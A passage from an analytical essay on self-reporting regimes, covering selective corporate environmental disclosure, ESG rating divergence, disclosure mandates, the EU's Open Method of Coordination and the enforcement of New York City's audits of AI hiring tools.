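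In their example, a railway company looks very open because it publishes 22 of its 27 indicators, or 81%, but those 22 account for only 51% of the damage. Its score for selective disclosure is the difference, 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A firm that publishes only its worst indicator gets a negative score, because that indicator makes up a larger share of the damage than of the indicators.

Marquis and Toffel applied the measure to 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. The average score was −0.10, which means that companies on average reported a larger share of their damage than of their indicators. More damaging companies were less selective. A company with environmental performance one standard deviation worse scored about 0.10 lower, which is nearly half a standard deviation of the score. The link was stronger in countries with more environmental groups per head and in those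 with better protection for civil liberties. Marquis and Toffel conclude that notorious polluters expect scrutiny and fear exposure.

That explanation is plausible, but the measure may account for part of the result. Greenhouse gases cause most of the damage from a steelworks, so a steelmaker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions gets a low score. If heavy polluters are often in this position, they will look candid after publishing just one figure. Marquis and Toffel controlled for industry, which should remove some of the problem. The measure also does not show whether the published figures are true.

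The US Department of Energy ran a voluntary register where companies could report their reductions in greenhouse gas emissions. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared these reports with actual emissions. Taken together, the participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas the emissions of companies that stayed out of the programme fell. According to a radio report, Norris's *Power Plants Dirtier Than Claimed*, 60% of the companies that claimed a reduction had increased their emissions. A power company can do this without inventing anything by reporting the savings from one efficient project and omitting the plant that ran for longer. Lyon told Norris that "the company will tell you the good stuff and not the bad stuff" unless someone forces it to tell the rest.

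The power companies that joined the register tended to be large and under strong regulatory pressure, which seems to contradict the idea that scrutiny makes firms candid. The kind of scrutiny may matter. Regulatory pressure gave companies a reason to show progress, and the register let them decide what counted as progress. But pressure from environmental groups made firms less likely to join. Kim and Lyon suggest that these groups saw the programme as greenwash. A partial report is probably less likely to satisfy a critic who can recognise omissions than a regulator who wants to see participation.

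Counting the firms that respond to a questionnaire can overstate how much investors learn from it. Stanny (2013) studied how S&P 500 companies answered a questionnaire from the Carbon Disclosure Project (CDP) between 2006 and 2008. Over that period, more firms responded and more disclosed their emissions, but many returned the questionnaire without stating how much they emitted or how they had calculated it.

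### Plants that change owners

Real companies have made sales like Alder's. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied companies' sales of polluting industrial plants. Firms tended to sell after an environmental incident had put them under pressure, and pollution did not decline after the sale. The buyers faced weaker environmental pressure and had supply-chain relationships or joint ventures with the sellers, much as Birch does with Alder.

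After the sales, the sellers drew attention to their sustainable policies in conference calls with investors, received better environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings and had lower compliance costs. Duchin and colleagues found most of these patterns only when the plant was a polluting one. This makes it likely that environmental pressure caused the sales, rather than the many ordinary reasons firms have for selling plants, though it doesn't prove what any particular manager had in mind.

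Schools in Texas did something similar when they raised their pass rates by removing weak pupils from the count. A supervisor can correct for this by tracking the old plant's emissions after the sale, as Deming and colleagues tracked pupils who changed schools, or by removing the plant from the earlier year's figure as well. With the second method, Alder would report 40,000 tonnes in both years and no reduction.

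### Why outside ratings correct so little

ESG ratings are a limited check on what firms choose to report. An agency can compare many firms and discount flattering disclosures, but agencies disagree with one another. MIT Sloan reported an average correlation of 0.61 between the ratings of five prominent agencies, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2019), in *Aggregate Confusion*, asked where the disagreement comes from. They sorted 709 indicators into a common set of categories and separated three sources:

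- Differences in *scope* arise when one agency rates a topic, such as lobbying, and another ignores it. They account for 38% of the divergence.
- Differences in *measurement* arise when agencies rate the same topic with different data. One may check whether a firm has a code of conduct, while another counts incidents. They account for 56%.
- Differences in *weight*, which arise when agencies attach different importance to the same topic, account for only 6%.

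Reweighting the agencies' scores cannot settle whether Alder's safety is good when one agency has read its safety policy and another has counted its accidents. It would be enough for an investor who cares more about safety than lobbying if the agencies differed mainly over weights. Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which an agency's overall view of a firm influenced the firm's scores in specific categories. A firm that improves its image by selling a dirty plant could therefore gain points on topics unrelated to the plant.

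Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making every ESG rating agency use the same method. They argue that this would lock in an imperfect measure that firms could manipulate, and that agencies would lose the incentive to improve it. They also find that ESG scores, though noisy, contain some useful information, especially in their relationship with stock returns. Their objection applies to standardising how agencies judge firms, and does not rule out standardising the figures that agencies use.

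### Text that commits a firm to little

Much of a sustainability report is prose, which is harder to compare than numbers. Bingler and colleagues trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to classify what companies write about the climate. They first used it on firms that supported the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, which had published voluntary recommendations for reporting climate risk. *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* concluded that this support was mostly cheap talk and that firms mainly reported non-material climate information.

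A larger study, *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024), analysed 14,584 annual reports by companies in the MSCI World share index from 2010 to 2020. It measured cheap talk by how imprecise a firm's statements were. An earlier version, *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives* (Leippold, Bingler and colleagues, 2022), reported less cheap talk where climate initiatives engaged with particular firms, while voluntary disclosure frameworks remained susceptible to it. An investor can press management to explain a vague word such as "substantially", which a framework that accepts any text under the right heading does not require.

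A firm can set a precise target and still miss it or misstate its emissions. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026) cites Cohen and colleagues, who documented pervasive misstatement of emissions by American public companies, and Jiang and colleagues, who found a muted market reaction when firms missed their carbon-reduction targets. If investors hardly react to a missed target, a firm risks little by setting a precise one.

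### Two forms of decoupling

These cases include two failures that look alike from outside. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell reconsidered decoupling, which organisation theorists had mostly understood as a gap between what an organisation adopts on paper and what it does. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, call this classic form policy–practice decoupling. It is the same as symbolic compliance. Bromley and Powell distinguish it from means–ends decoupling, in which the organisation carries out its policy faithfully but the policy does little to achieve its goal.

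Suppose Alder announces that every plant will have a yearly environmental audit. If the audits never take place, Alder isn't following its policy, and an inspector can discover this by asking for the audit files. Now suppose the audits all take place, but the auditors only check whether each plant's permits are in order. The files are complete and the staff have worked hard. The plants pollute as much as before, but an inspector who compares practice with policy will find nothing wrong.

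Alder's sale of the old plant can be a failure of the second form. If its policy was to halve direct emissions by 2030, the sale achieved that early, and an honest auditor will confirm it. But Alder's direct emissions no longer track its effect on the climate.

Stricter enforcement is a remedy for policy–practice decoupling, but it can worsen means–ends decoupling by binding the firm more tightly to a policy that does not work. Means–ends decoupling is most common where outsiders struggle to see what organisations do, work out which practices cause which results, and measure those results. Detecting it requires measuring outcomes separately from activities. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for the same in research, which has mostly examined whether companies implement their programmes and less often what the programmes achieve.

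### Two mandates that changed conduct

Since 2010, the US Dodd-Frank Act has required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their mine-safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public, so Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, used the requirement to isolate the effect of putting known facts in front of investors. They compared mines whose owners had to include the records with mines whose owners did not.

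At the affected mines, safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% relative to other mines. The study covered 151 registered owners, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the study, found that when a company disclosed an imminent danger order, its value fell by 0.39% on average. Christensen and colleagues also found suggestive evidence of lower productivity, which may have been a consequence of the safety improvement.

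This success differs from the voluntary registers because mine owners must publish citations that government inspectors issue. An owner cannot decide that a citation is immaterial or reword it to sound more favorable.

The British case is closer to a true self-report. In 2013 the United Kingdom began requiring listed companies incorporated there to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared the affected firms with other European firms before and after the change. The affected firms cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the control group, and their margins did not fall significantly.

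The size of this effect is uncertain, but all the estimates point in the same direction. Downar and colleagues had put it at 14% to 18% in a discussion paper the year before, and Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated about 16%. Jouvenot and Krueger also report that firms reduced emissions through costly operational changes, which is some evidence that they did more than redraw their reporting boundaries.

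Both mandates produced comparable figures that readers could act on. The British law required firms to report emissions in a standardised form, and a citation means roughly the same at one mine as at another. Firms that disclosed low emissions compared with others in their industry gained on the stock market, and firms that disclosed high ones lost. Jouvenot and Krueger think that pressure from institutional investors, other stakeholders and competitors together explains the cuts in emissions. The figures in the Department of Energy's register were less comparable and harder to act on, because each company chose which reductions to report and readers could not easily see the rest.

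Two successful mandates are too few to establish a general rule, and the muted reaction to missed carbon targets suggests that investors don't always use the power they have. But the mining study shows that disclosure can work without revealing secrets, because reprinting records that were already public had an effect.

### The EU's directive and its revision

The European Union tried to make sustainability reports comparable on a much larger scale with its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), adopted in 2022 and meant to cover about 50,000 companies. The directive requires common standards and outside assurance. It also uses "double materiality", which means a firm must report a topic if it matters to the firm's finances or if the firm's effect on people or the environment is significant. Alder would have to report the dead fish under that test. The largest listed companies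 published their first reports under the directive in 2025.

By then the EU was already scaling back the directive. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify it, and in April the EU postponed reporting by two years for companies that had not yet started. Negotiators agreed in December to limit the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. Parliament approved the agreement that month, and the Council of member states followed in February 2026. The Commission had estimated that its milder proposal would exempt about 80% of the companies covered. The advisory body that drafts the standards proposed to cut the mandatory data points by 61%. The revised directive kept the requirements for double materiality and limited outside assurance.

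Supporters of the revision argue that shorter reports could be more useful. They say companies were spending money on consultants and data that few people would read, and that large firms passed the burden on to small suppliers through questionnaires. The research partly supports them. A long list of required topics encourages the kind of text Bingler and colleagues found, and neither the mining law nor the British one required hundreds of data points.

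Opponents reply that most of the lost information will come from companies that no longer report at all. The European Central Bank warned in 2025 that it and the banks it supervises need such data to judge climate risk. Firms also become harder to compare as fewer in an industry report. The new threshold creates another boundary too: if Birch has 900 employees, the old plant now belongs to a company with no duty to report under the directive. Emissions trading records may still show the plant's carbon emissions, but its effects on workers and the river could disappear from corporate reports unless Alder chooses to trace them through its supply chain.

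The two sides are partly arguing about different cuts. Removing data points that nobody compares probably does little harm, while removing companies takes away their figures and a basis for judging other companies' figures. The revision does both, and it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on what firms do.

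## Peer review without consequences: the Open Method of Coordination

Schools report to the state and companies report to investors, but neither have to explain their figures to peers doing the same work. The Open Method of Coordination (OMC) adds this peer review. EU heads of government launched it at Lisbon in March 2000 for fields where the Union has little or no power to legislate, including poverty, pensions and health care. A government that ignores its peers' advice faces no sanction. In social policy, the EU also lacked a penalty default, a harsher rule held in reserve, which Sabel and Zeitlin thought peer review needed.

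*Inside the Social OMC's Learning Tools* (Lelie and Vanhercke, 2013) gives the most detailed description, following the method's social protection and social inclusion branch through its first decade. Lelie and Vanhercke were insiders. Lelie worked for the Belgian social security ministry and Vanhercke for the European Social Observatory, a research institute. They believe other scholars have underrated the method, so their account may favor it, but critics could also use much of the detail.

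### Objectives that everyone could accept

A cycle usually took three years and began with the common objectives. Governments of left and right had to adopt these unanimously, so they kept them vague. One objective was "access for all to the resources, rights and services needed for participation in society". No government could easily object to that or clearly fail to meet it.

Even the name of the field, "social inclusion", was a compromise. Kröger (2009) recounts in *The Open Method of Coordination* that the French delegation resisted the British term "poverty" and the British resisted the French term "social exclusion", so they settled on a neutral one. Kröger thinks such vagueness hinders learning, because governments that do not share a goal can each take what they like from the text. Lelie and Vanhercke reply that a vague objective at least starts a discussion, and that the objectives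 did commit governments to a balance. On pensions, for instance, governments had to consider both whether pensioners had enough to live on and whether the state could afford to pay them.

### How officials chose the indicators

Since the objectives were loose, much depended on the indicators. The Indicators Sub-Group, a working group of delegates from every member state and the European Commission, developed them. One of its written criteria was that an indicator should respond to policy but not be open to manipulation. According to Lelie and Vanhercke, its debates were a peculiar mixture of technical arguments and political motives. They consider the indicators valuable mainly because governments agreed on them, which ended arguments about concepts and data that could have gone on for ever.

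Poverty was the hardest case. The first indicators, agreed in 2001, measured it by the share of people whose income falls below a line based on their own country's median income. If the line is 60% of the median, someone with €11,000 counts as poor where the median is €20,000, but someone with €4,000 does not where the median is €6,000. Some of the ten countries that joined the EU in 2004 had low living standards but fairly equal incomes, so they appeared among the best performers. In the ranking published in 2010, the Czech Republic had the lowest poverty rate, and Slovakia's was also among the lowest.

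After much pressure for a more balanced picture, the governments added a second measure in 2009. It counts people who cannot afford at least three of nine items, such as adequate heating, a washing machine or a week's annual holiday. The list is the same in every country. Adding the measure addressed national sensitivities and also made statistical sense, and it improved the set of indicators.

Denmark's objection led to a more awkward compromise. Its government insisted that income should include imputed rent, the benefit people get from living in a home they own. There was no agreement on this, and imputed rent had not been calculated for every country, so the reports gave two figures for Denmark. The two figures are next to each other in the 2010 ranking, which suggests the dispute made little difference to Denmark's position. In other cases the Commission let a government add a footnote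 about the reliability of its data.

Governments also more readily accepted being ranked on many indicators than on one, because a good result on one could offset a bad result on another. They could not agree on any EU-wide target for social inclusion before 2010. Proposals to ask people how healthy they felt met the objection that cultural differences would bias the comparison. That may well be true, but the objection also suits a country that expects to do badly.

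The indicators could still be informative. A 2008 report on child poverty rated countries from "+++" to "---" on their results and on three possible causes. Ireland ("-") and Italy ("--") both received negative ratings for their results. Ireland rated very poorly on children in jobless households but fairly well on poverty among working families. In Italy, by contrast, few children lived in jobless households, but many had working parents who were poor, and benefits did little to help. Irish and Italian ministers could learn from these ratings that their countries had different problems. The foreword nevertheless assured governments that nobody had used the indicators "to name and shame".

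### The report and the two kinds of review

Each government then wrote its national report, following an outline agreed with the Commission. In the early years the report was a full plan against poverty and exclusion, written every second year. From 2006 governments covered only a few priorities, and in the years between full reports they answered a questionnaire on a single theme, such as homelessness. They did not normally publish the answers.

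There were two very different kinds of "OMC peer review", and scholars often don't say which they mean. The first took place in the Social Protection Committee, a body of national officials that meets in Brussels. In its early form, 50 to 60 people sat in one room while each country presented its entire plan, with almost no time for discussion. Lelie and Vanhercke, who defend the method, call these meetings "endless and frankly tedious".

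The committee later split into working groups. In autumn 2008, 14 of these groups reviewed the national strategies of two countries each. Each country had 15 minutes to present its strategy. Two other countries had five minutes each to assess it and ask questions, the presenter had five minutes to reply, and everyone else shared the last 15. The review of a national strategy on pensions or health care therefore lasted 45 minutes.

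The second kind, financed by an EU programme called PROGRESS, examined a single policy in the country that ran it. Eight to ten of these reviews took place each year. Prospective hosts proposed subjects, and the committee's delegates chose the reviews that most of them wanted to attend. Seven or eight other countries usually took part, each sending an official and an expert from outside government. An independent specialist wrote a discussion paper in advance, and the visitors could send written comments. On the first day they heard about the policy and often went to see it in practice. On the second day they discussed its weaknesses and whether it would work elsewhere.

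| | Review in the committee | Review hosted by one country |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | National strategies or a common theme | One policy, proposed by the host |
| Participants | Usually more than 60, nearly all officials | Usually 30 to 40, including outside experts and campaign groups |
| Time for one country | 45 minutes (in 2008) | Two days |
| Published record | Little or none | Papers, reports and, for a time, minutes |
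| Link to the EU's conclusions | Direct | Weak |

I think the last row is the most revealing. The official conclusions drew on the work of a committee that had hardly any time to test claims, while the reviewers who did have time had little influence on those conclusions.

Hosted reviews were also flawed, because many hosts presented a policy that had gone well. Often it was a pilot project that had not yet been evaluated, so visitors had no data to challenge the hosts with. But some hosts presented a failing policy and asked for help, and Lelie and Vanhercke report that discussions of planned reforms were often quite critical. The Commission also asked hosts to bring people who used the service, so visitors could question them. After a 2004 review of Britain's strategy for people sleeping rough, FEANTSA, a European federation of homelessness organisations, ran its own "shadow" review. It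 sent a summary and a questionnaire to its members, who worked with homeless people in other countries.

### Conclusions and revision

The Commission drafted the joint report at the end of the year, discussed it with governments and campaign groups, and submitted it to national ministers for approval. The agreed text was only about 10 to 15 pages. A longer supporting document, for which the Commission alone was responsible, ranked countries and listed "challenges" for each one. The Commission chose this diplomatic word because the EU treaty did not provide for recommendations to individual countries on social protection.

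Lelie and Vanhercke counted how often certain subjects appeared among these challenges between 2002 and 2009. Better monitoring came up 58 times, more than any other subject they counted. Regional inequality came up 32 times, housing 29 times, and child poverty and related issues 22 times. They think a call for better monitoring was sometimes the Commission's polite way of pointing to a doubtful policy. If so, only readers familiar with this practice would have recognized the criticism. Other challenges were explicit. The Commission told Germany to make sure its Hartz IV benefit reform did not push more people into poverty, and told Luxembourg to limit its overuse of antibiotics.

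The final step, revision, did take place. The poverty measures changed, the committee stopped holding marathon sessions, and in 2006 the EU merged three separate processes on inclusion, pensions and health care into one. The process could therefore correct its own procedures, as Sabel and Zeitlin's theory requires, but these revisions don't show whether governments changed anything besides the procedures.

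### Signs of ritual, and what the defenders say

Most of the published criticism concerns how the OMC worked in practice. Kröger reviewed it in the introduction to a collection of new studies, drawing on her own research and on work by others, including Bernard Casey and Michael Gold. She describes problems at nearly every step:

- National reports were over-enthusiastic accounts by governments and seldom gave details of particular policies.
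- The joint reports picked out a few "good practices", without making clear who had chosen them or by what criteria.
- Senior politicians rarely took part. The officials who did often lacked the money or authority to act on what they had heard, and some lacked the languages for a proper discussion.
- Lessons seldom travelled from the meeting into the ministry at home.

In one of the studies she introduces, Horvath examined how the Social Protection Committee worked. It had many delegates and they changed often, so newcomers did not know what the committee had already agreed. The agenda was so full that delegates hoped "not everybody will speak". National instructions also limited what delegates could say. These ordinary features of a large committee could turn a review into a ritual even if everyone wanted to learn.

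Kröger lists Hatzopoulos among those who regard the OMC as symbolic politics with little effect on policy. She also cites mixed findings from Hamel and Vanhercke, who report that governments lacked political will, but that national statistics improved and ministries cooperated more closely.

Lelie and Vanhercke answer that many critics judged the method by its design rather than by what it did. These critics saw no sanctions in the rules and concluded that nothing could happen. Lelie and Vanhercke add that much of this literature relied on outdated descriptions, and that complaints about "peer review" often referred to the early plenary sessions, which had already ended. Their reply is fair against some critics, but weaker against Horvath, who studied how delegates behaved, and against the complaint that a good review had no follow-up. Their own comparison of the two kinds of review partly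 confirms that complaint.

They also have some positive evidence. In 2011 and 2012 the European Social Observatory and a Lithuanian institute, PPMI, carried out the first systematic assessment of the hosted reviews. It found little sign that any single review directly changed what the host country did, and that one of the hosts' motives was to show off to other Europeans. But officials sometimes changed their minds about a policy while explaining it to foreigners, and participants felt more pressure than the assessors had expected. Some reviews, though, only gave a government outside approval for what it already believed.

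According to Lelie and Vanhercke, the OMC had its strongest effect when people within a country used it for their own purposes. An official or campaigner who already wanted action on child poverty could cite a bad ranking or a European objective to get a hearing. This would explain why a method with no sanctions had effects only in some countries, since it depended on someone there wanting to use it. It also means that the OMC could amplify a demand for reform but rarely create one.

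It is hard to know how far to believe either side. Vanhercke's institute helped carry out the assessment he cites, and he found some of the clearest effects on pensions in Belgium, which Kröger thinks is probably the country where they were most likely. But interviews can mislead critics too. Kröger points out that a government may deny that Brussels influenced a reform to look independent, or blame Brussels for an unpopular reform it had already planned. I would put most weight on findings that run against the interests of the people reporting them, such as the defenders' admission that individual reviews had little direct effect.

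### Salais on comparison as scoring

The OMC's employment branch, the European Employment Strategy, began in 1997. It had targets, published scores and recommendations to individual governments. In *La politique des indicateurs*, the French economist Robert Salais (2003) argued that comparison within the strategy had shrunk to a scoring exercise. He explicitly presented this as a hypothesis, and it helps to keep his argument separate from his data.

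The argument starts with the technique's origins in business, where a company that falls behind can identify what a competitor does better, copy it and persuade its own staff to adopt it. Each step is harder for governments, because their many aims conflict and nobody can reliably trace a gap in employment rates to a particular policy. So the comparison ends with a ranking. The Commission urges the countries at the bottom to improve but leaves them to work out how, and the easiest way to rise in the ranking may be to change how they count people.

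Salais describes the result as a cooperative game. A government wants to show progress and the Commission wants to show that its strategy works, so neither has much to gain from checking whether a better score means better employment. He does not accuse officials of cynicism, because they are trying to help unemployed people, stay within a budget and produce good figures at once. The rules of their agencies have come to reflect all three aims.

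Salais's clearest data concern the choice of indicator. At Lisbon, the EU set 2010 employment targets of 70% for people of working age and 60% for women. These targets counted every job equally, regardless of hours. Salais shows how correcting for part-time work changes women's employment rates for 2001.

| Women's employment rate, 2001 | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|
| Every job counts equally | 65.1% | 56.1% |
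| Corrected for part-time work | 50.2% | 50.0% |

Britain had already met the target for women on the first measure, and France had not. The two countries were level on the second, and France rose from tenth to seventh place. The difference arose because the official measure favoured countries with many part-time jobs, not because any government had falsified its data. A French official who looked only at the official ranking might have concluded that France should create more part-time jobs.

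Salais also shows that nobody checked some of the figures. National administrations supplied their own data on, for example, what share of unemployed people had started an individual action plan in their first months of unemployment, and the Commission used the data as supplied. Some countries reported 100%. He comments that either the indicator meant nothing or the country had designed its procedure to produce that result.

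In several countries, someone who left the unemployment register for a training scheme and came back without a job counted as newly unemployed. An employment office might have 100 unemployed people on its register, 40 of whom have been out of work for more than a year. It sends 20 of those 40 on a course, after which five find jobs and 15 return. There are now 95 unemployed people, of whom 20, or 21%, are registered as long-term unemployed. If the 15 had kept their earlier record, the figure would be 35, or 37%. The five jobs therefore explain only the fall from 40% to 37%, and the rest of the apparent improvement comes from counting the 15 who returned as newly unemployed.

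Finally, Salais draws on interviews with French statisticians who had helped choose the European indicators. They said each country promoted the definition that suited it best. Their testimony is valuable, but it comes from one delegation talking about the others as well as itself. Salais expects similar behaviour elsewhere and gives examples from Britain and the Netherlands, but acknowledges that the necessary study had not yet been done.

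His paper therefore shows that the indicators could mislead and that governments had ways to improve them without improving employment. Salais says these gains last only if public spending keeps rising, because the government has to find more and more temporary places for unemployed people. The paper does not measure how much of the reported progress came from such methods. It also contains evidence that the strategy did some good. The French public employment service gained staff and money, partly from European funds, and its advisers increased their time with each jobseeker from 20 minutes to about half an hour. Its deputy director said that the European discussions had influenced its plans. Salais accepts that the service really improved, though he worries that advisers would use the extra time to push people into whatever job was available.

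### A method with two purposes

Part of the disagreement may come from expecting the OMC to serve two purposes. In *Recalibrating the Open Method of Coordination*, Borrás and Radaelli (2010) reviewed research across several policy fields and found a mixed record. They attribute most of the problems to a mismatch between governments' goals for the method and the instruments they used.

Governments that do not know what works need to experiment and hear about failures, but targets and monitoring from above give them a reason to hide failures. Targets make sense when governments know what works and want everyone to do it, but somebody then has to deal with the countries that fall behind. The OMC put enough pressure on governments to discourage candour, but it had poor means of getting those that fell behind to comply.

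Borrás and Radaelli propose separating the method's two uses, learning and convergence. For learning, they recommend reviews devoted to particular themes, better databases of national policies and more intelligent indicators. For convergence, they want tighter national reports, independent evaluation of those reports and stronger pressure on governments that do not comply. Their diagnosis fits the hosted reviews well, since these were most useful when a government brought a problem, and nobody ranked the participants. However, their proposal had not been tried as a whole.

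### Whether stakes decide the form of failure

Low stakes may produce ritual and high stakes gaming, and a recent low-stakes case fits this pattern. Wroblewski (2026), in *Strengthening a weak policy area through monitoring*, examined gender equality policy in the European Research Area, the EU's project for coordinating national research. Using policy documents and a survey of national authorities, she compared what governments did with an ideal OMC cycle and found that they had carried out only part of it. There was too little monitoring to show which policies worked, and the Commission and governments had too little discussion about what they were trying to achieve, so they could hardly identify good practice or learn from each other.

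Between 2015 and 2020, countries were expected to set out their commitments in national action plans. Under the agenda that followed, they could choose whether to take part in the action on gender equality. Wroblewski recommends making action plans and reports compulsory. That would fill a gap in the cycle, but her study assumes without testing that a complete cycle leads to effective policy. The early poverty plans were also compulsory, and they led to the plenary sessions that participants found boring.

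The employment strategy does not fit the simple rule, because Salais found signs of gaming there even though it had no sanctions. This is probably because its numbers already mattered in domestic politics. French governments had been managing the unemployment statistics since the 1970s because voters and newspapers followed them, and the European indicators gave them a new use for this habit. The New York teachers who raised marks without any pressure from school ratings also show that people change numbers for reasons other than avoiding an official penalty.

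The EU's budget rules would make a good test, since they limit government deficits to 3% and, unlike the OMC, allow for sanctions. Salais suggests in passing that governments manipulated budget data to meet these rules in much the same way, but he gives no figures. He also notes that several large countries wanted to be free of the limit and that governments did not always follow the recommendations they received. A government facing possible sanctions may therefore adjust its accounts, fight the rule or, if it doubts that anyone will apply the sanctions, do very little.

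These cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of stakes. For example, the employment strategy had simple numerical targets, while social inclusion had many indicators and vague goals, which give governments little to game. Still, an indicator can be gamed even if the supervisor attaches no penalty to it. If ministers or newspapers already care about the figure, the people who report it may have adjusted it before their peers see it.

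## What reports on AI deployment have contained so far

Governments have only recently begun to collect reports on AI in use, and four reporting systems have produced enough for outsiders to examine. New York City makes employers publish audits of hiring tools, the EU collects online platforms' reasons for restricting content, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes AI companies' answers to a questionnaire, and US federal agencies list their own uses of AI.

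Outsiders have mostly found gaps in these reports, and a gap is hard to interpret. Suppose Nevada's benefits agency, DETR, had to report any tool that "decides" appeals, and it reported none. It may have ignored the law. It may have concluded in good faith that a tool which only drafts rulings doesn't decide anything, in which case the definition is unclear. Or its managers may have reworded the office manual so that the tool no longer counts, while referees go on signing its drafts, which would be gaming. If DETR instead filed a review policy that no referee follows, that would be symbolic compliance, and the report would show no gap. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what happened inside the agency and why. Most researchers who have studied the four systems had only published documents, so they can't show intent.

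### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have the tool tested for bias every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the "impact ratio" for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

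Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one of them needs an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audit reports and notices in the autumn of 2023. They searched as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit report and 12 had published a notice.

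These counts do not give a rate of violation. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it prefers not to publish, or that it posted somewhere the students did not find. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where the public cannot tell which of these explanations applies. Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, a change in conduct that a count of audits would miss. Another employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

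Suspiciously few of the published impact ratios, nine of 386, were below 0.8. In a companion study, people who had worked in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. A client has a motive to withhold a low ratio, because publishing it could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant bring a case. This is the clearest sign of deliberate concealment in any of the four systems, and it resembles the selective disclosure found in corporate sustainability reports. But the evidence comes from interviews, and Wright and colleagues say they cannot prove concealment with their own data. They also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply to them, and it may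 have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law. Many audits lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.84, and another 400 applicants did not state their sex. If those 400 were 200 men, of whom the tool selected 120, and 200 women, of whom it selected 60, the true ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.52, or 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues show that counting the missing applicants could often push a tool below the four-fifths line in this way. Applicants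 are usually free to leave the question blank, so the data can be missing without bad intent from anyone.

They also noticed employers and auditors posting each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the previous year's results. The law allows this because it requires a summary of only the latest audit. The city keeps no central collection of audits either, so it is hard to see whether a tool has improved.

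### The city's own checks

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The review covered only companies that had published something, so even a perfect review would have revealed nothing about employers that had not.

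The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had kept it to a complaint-driven approach. The claim about non-compliance is weak because the department had neither a working way to receive complaints nor a sound review of the published audits. The claim about resources may well be true, and would also explain why the department made little use of its formal enforcement workbook and its arrangement with the city's technology office. An outsider could interpret that limited use as symbolic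 compliance by the regulator or as the result of a staff shortage.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain, or to set up a process to look for violations that nobody has reported. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's staff found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. The underlying difficulty, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), is that the system often depends on employers to identify themselves.

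The department has since become more active under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and a policy statement warning companies against algorithms that harm workers. The department's record settlement, $131.5 million with the delivery company DoorDash, concerned couriers' pay. It is too early to know whether the department will give hiring tools the same attention.

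### The EU's database of moderation decisions

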